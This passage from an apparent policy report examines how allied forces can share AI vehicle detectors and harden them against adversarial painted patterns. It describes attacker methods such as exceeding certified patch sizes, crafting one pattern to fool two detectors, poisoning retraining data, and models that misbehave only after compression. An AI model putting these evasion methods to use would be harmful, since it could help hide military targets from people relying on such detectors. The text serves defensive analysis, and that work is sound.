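The proofs behind certified defences reduce accuracy and add computing time. With one patch per image, the two certified defences that Zheng's team tested on YOLOv3 scored about 69, while the best uncertified ones scored about 87. The computation for one of the certified methods grows exponentially with the number of patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that another method's certified accuracy fell sharply as the patches got larger. An attacker who knows the size limit a proof covers can exceed it with a larger patch. None of these tests used aerial images.

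*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) reported that researchers had beaten each new defence of this kind soon after it appeared. It concluded that protection was more likely to come from the system around the model, through redundant parts and people who can intervene. *ARMOR* improves on the defences that existed in 2020, but its remaining failures are a good reason to want a second source.

### Different models and sensors on purpose

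Suppose two allies run copies of one detector that misses 10% of plain trucks and 90% of patterned ones. The copies make the same mistakes, so the second adds nothing. Now one ally switches to a weaker detector of a different design, which misses 15% of plain trucks and 40% of patterned ones. If the two fail independently and either report is enough to put a truck on the map, the map misses

0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of plain trucks and 0.90 × 0.40 = 36% of patterned ones.

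The gain is large even though the new detector is worse on its own. But if the old detector raises a false alarm over 10% of empty clearings and the new one over 15%, 1,000 empty clearings now produce 235 false entries instead of 100. (The numbers are invented, and full independence is optimistic.)

The transfer experiments support the general idea, but in several pairs of different designs, one pattern could fool both. An informed attacker would compute a pattern against both detectors at once, or throw a net over the truck to defeat every camera. Radar is therefore usually a better second source than another camera model, which is consistent with Preece and colleagues' result with mixed sensors.

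Diversity also makes interoperability harder, since allies have to train, test and maintain more models and reconcile more sets of labels. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has mostly pursued interoperability instead. In April 2023 the three countries put jointly developed AI on each other's drones at Upavon in England and exchanged models, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). This makes it easier for one country's troops to use another's drones, but it could also give all three countries' systems the same weakness.

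Asking every supplier which base model and training data it used is cheaper than buying another detector. Two products with different names may turn out to share a base model or much of their training data, and the allies could then stop counting them as independent.

### Sending more than a label

The officer in country C could judge "missile launcher, 0.71" better with a few more fields. Each of them also gives something away.

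| Sent with the label | What it lets the receiver do | Why the sender may hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, time and an identifier for the image | Avoid counting one observation twice | It shows where a satellite or drone was |
| Model version and base model | See whether two reports could share a weakness | It tells an enemy which model to steal or imitate |
| Calibrated confidence, runner-up label and past error rate | Decide whether to look again | An enemy who reads the scores can use them to improve a pattern |
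| A small piece of the image | Notice stripes, or a hose reel | It shows how good the sensor is |

Bandwidth is less of an obstacle if partners send only the part of the image around the launcher. A square of 100 by 100 pixels covers 50 by 50 metres of ground and takes about 10 kilobytes at one byte per pixel, before compression, while a full scene of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels takes 400 megabytes.

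Secrecy is the harder problem. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on its use of AI, requires a model developed with classified data to carry at least the same classification as the data. The classification may be higher because the model combines many secrets. A detector trained on secret pictures of a launcher is therefore secret, and a list of the launchers it misses probably will be too. Each additional nation may be cleared to see a different part of this material.

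Partners could get some of the benefit of sharing information without revealing secrets. For example, a coalition office could give every model a family code that shows only which models have a common ancestor. The officer in C would learn that the reports from A and B together provide little more evidence than one report, without learning what either country had bought. A could also send a blurred image, or have an analyst answer a specific question, such as whether the vehicle has a hose reel.

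Intelligence staff already have a scale they could adapt. The Admiralty code, which NATO countries use, grades a source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the credibility of the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that nobody can judge. Three changes would make it fit classifiers better:

- The reliability grade should belong to a model version, a sensor and a type of object, because a detector that earns a B on tanks in summer may deserve a D on launchers under snow.
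- A new or freshly updated model should start at F, whatever its country's reputation.
- A grade of 1 should require a source that doesn't share the model, the image or the training data. Otherwise two copies of one detector could "confirm" each other.

Grading detectors by letter would require little more than training and record-keeping, but a grade can't show that someone has altered today's image, and the detector an enemy has studied may have an excellent record. The case for sending more than a label rests mostly on reasoning. Partners need provenance to correct for double counting, and an analyst who receives only text can't see stripes in the image. There seems to be no experiment that measures how many adversarial examples the extra fields would help a coalition catch.

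Allies also share models. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, advise checking the digital signature or checksum of any outside model and running it in isolation before use. They cite the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. As with signed reports, a valid checksum doesn't show that the content is sound. Smith and Ingram also describe attacks in which a model misbehaves only after someone compresses it to run on a small computer. An ally that compresses a partner's detector to fit on a drone should therefore test the compressed version.

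### Testing together, and deciding whom to warn

Allies could test whether their detectors share weaknesses without sharing the detectors themselves. One nation films 100 patterned trucks and gives everyone the footage. Each nation runs its own detector in private and returns only a list of the trucks it missed. If nations A and B each miss 20 trucks, about four should appear on both lists if their errors are independent. If 18 appear on both, agreement between the two detectors is much weaker evidence than the map suggests.

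Such a trial needs vehicles, a test range and some trust, because even a list of misses is sensitive. It also covers only the patterns someone thought to try. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, says it is impossible to test for every possible backdoor trigger. It recommends that red teams work closely with ordinary testers. A red team finds attacks that work, and testers then check whether the system's monitors detect the resulting failures. The same division of labour would suit tests of patterns painted on vehicles.

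Deciding what to do about a discovered weakness is harder. If partner A finds that stripes hide trucks from a detector that many allies use, a warning lets them stop assuming that a road is clear because the detector finds no trucks. Without the warning, they may send people down a road where trucks are hidden. But a warning can leak. If A tells 31 partners and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%. If A tells only the four partners that use the detector on the front line, the chance is about 4%.

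Software companies often keep a flaw quiet until a repair is ready, which works badly if no full repair exists. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) found many weaknesses in generative AI that developers can only partly patch. The same is true of the detectors in the hardening tests, so an ally that waited for a full repair might never warn anyone.

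How widely A should share a weakness depends largely on what the enemy already knows. If A found it in a laboratory and nobody has used it, there is a good case for telling a few developers first. Once striped trucks are on the road, the enemy knows about the stripes but not whether they work. A could then warn everyone not to treat an empty camera report as a clear road, and share the measured miss rate only with a smaller group. Alhajjar and colleagues also call for criteria for cataloguing AI weaknesses. A coalition would need these for any shared list, because without agreed names two allies could report the same flaw as two different ones.

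### Retraining, and who may change a shared model

Retraining works well against a known change, as RAND's simulation with metal reflectors showed. Variety in the training examples matters more than similarity to the last attack. Zheng's team retrained SAC, one of the weaker patch-removal methods, on many kinds of patch, and its average precision on a kind not used in the retraining rose from 4 to 71. Another method improved only from 18 to 22 on the same patches, so variety doesn't help every method equally.

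The enemy can respond by repainting. Suppose a detector finds 40% of newly painted trucks and 85% after retraining, and the crews change the paint every 30 days. If retraining takes five days, the detector finds on average

(5 × 40% + 25 × 85%) / 30 = 77.5%

of the trucks. If it takes 20 days, the average is 55%. Lohn argued that finding a new attack generally costs less than retraining a model, and a tin of paint makes this especially plausible.

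Rapid retraining gives an attacker an opening. The National Academies warn that an enemy can poison the data used to update a system already in service. A crew that expects its opponents to collect pictures of striped trucks could paint stripes on civilian trucks too, so that the retrained detector flags them. Hasty retraining can also make the model worse at what it did well before, so the UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after every update.

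The AUKUS trials are good evidence that partners can update models very quickly. In the 2023 trial, the teams changed their joint models in flight to include new targets (Janes, 2023). The following year, during an American-hosted exercise, a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto drones from all three countries, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The announcement describes successful cooperation but reports no test against adversarial examples, and neither trial is evidence that the models resist attack.

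Allies that share a model need one agreed list of approved versions, even if several nations can propose changes. A workable rule might let any ally retrain a local copy in an emergency, provided it labels its reports with a new version number. The other allies would receive the change only after a second nation had tested it on images the first had never seen, and both had signed the file. Every user would keep the previous version in case the new one failed. This is slower than letting one nation push updates to all, but it prevents an enemy who gets into one nation's training data from changing every ally's detector overnight.

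### When one classifier's report is not enough

Coalition partners should decide how much confirmation to ask for based on what would happen if the label were wrong. The rules below are illustrative and do not come from any army's instructions.

| Decision | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| Send a drone to look | One classifier's report |
| Move a convoy to another road | One report and a person who has seen the image |
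| Call a road clear | A recent look by a second kind of sensor, and spot checks of "empty" images |
| Fire at a vehicle | A second kind of sensor and a person who has seen the image, with no unresolved disagreement |

When an adversarial example hides an object, the row about clear roads matters as much as the last row, which is the focus of most discussion of human control. Spot checks can reveal a problem without analysts having to view every image. If 20 of 1,000 supposedly empty images contain a hidden vehicle, an analyst who checks 50 at random and always spots the vehicle has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. A check of that size could reveal a widespread pattern but would probably miss a single launcher.

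The accidents and experiments in the previous section suggest that the details of confirmation matter. In a 2022 essay, Alhajjar expects people working with AI to recognise an attack and correct the system, but a tired analyst who sees only a label is unlikely to do so. The person confirming the label needs the image and enough time, and should give an opinion before seeing the label if possible. The second sensor should add an independent report, and the system should avoid the weakness in the Plymouth boat's scoring rule, which automatically lowered the score of anything the first sensor missed.

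Confirming a target takes time, and a launcher may move before the second look. An enemy who knows this could plant cheap false targets until the analysts fall behind. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance what to drop when the queue gets too long. If they drop the second look before a strike, the rule will protect civilians and allies only when the queue is short.

### What governments actually require

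The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes five ethical principles from 2022, including reliability, and a more detailed directive from 2024. The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Security analyses must consider attackers who use misleading inputs to induce wrong outputs, a description that fits adversarial examples. Staff must also report known weaknesses to the risk owner, the person responsible for accepting the risk, and record the provenance of training data. Experts "should", rather than must, check the output behind risky decisions. Teams can adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI projects.

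The directive also covers allies, but in less detail. A responsible senior officer must be satisfied that a foreign model meets British policy before using it. Before sharing a British model, the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. Weaknesses must be reported to the British risk owner, but the duty does not extend to telling an ally who is using the same model.

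American rules are more specific about testing. Under DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), tests of how well an AI system survives attack must include evasion and poisoning. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers haven't used for training, and support going back to an earlier version if a model goes wrong in service. Test plans must include model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. These cards would be a good starting point for what allies send one another. The manual doesn't set a minimum score for detectors under attack, and it doesn't yet cover generative AI.

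Under a separate 2023 directive, the Pentagon's chief operational tester evaluates whether testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons was realistic enough, "including potential adversary action", as quoted by the National Academies. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends, but does not require, adversarial testing earlier in development. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued under the department's new name, is binding and took effect in February. According to ExecutiveGov, it formalises adversarial testing and increases the emphasis on supply chains. Because it concerns cyber attacks, it probably does more to prevent models from being stolen or tampered with than to stop painted trucks from fooling a detector.

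NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, and Britain says its own are closely aligned with them. According to the British directive, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard in November 2024. Such a standard could give 32 nations a common test, but principles alone don't set a limit on how many trucks with adversarial patterns a member's detector may miss. The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 01 Risk Analysis*, from a working group on trustworthy AI, names adversarial attacks as a danger to military systems but places no duty on member states.

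The binding rules therefore apply mainly within each nation. British teams must consider misleading inputs and American teams must test for them, but neither document gives allies a right to the results.

### One striped truck, twice

Suppose a striped truck is carrying missiles to a launcher. Countries A and B both watch the road with cameras, and their detectors come from the same base model. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Each detector misses a striped truck 80% of the time, and when one misses it, the other almost always does too.

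With none of the measures in place, the detectors usually output nothing, so the map shows an empty road. The officer in country C takes the lack of detections from two allies as good evidence that the road is empty, and nobody looks at the images. If A's developers already know that stripes cause trouble, they have told only their own risk owner. The truck has a 20% chance of appearing on the map, and the chance will be the same for next month's truck.

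Now suppose the coalition has adopted several of the measures. The two camera reports carry the same family code, so the officer counts them as one. The rule for calling a road clear requires a second kind of sensor, and C's radar finds 80% of moving trucks. Its software keeps the contact on the map as "vehicle, type unknown" although no camera detector confirms it, and A releases a small piece of the matching image. An analyst recognises the truck in 70% of such cases. The chance of finding it is now

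0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 65%.

The analyst also spends part of the shift on tractors and delivery vans that the radar found and the cameras missed. But one of the images shows stripes, and A warns the others the same day. Each ally runs its own detector on the footage in private, and A and B turn out to have missed the same trucks. They retrain on stripes, swirls and plain colours, and a second nation tests the update before both sign it. If the new version misses 30% of striped trucks, the chance of finding the next one rises to

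0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 87%.

A truck parked under trees could still evade both the cameras and the radar. Crews may also have switched to a new disguise, such as orange paint, before every ally has installed the update.
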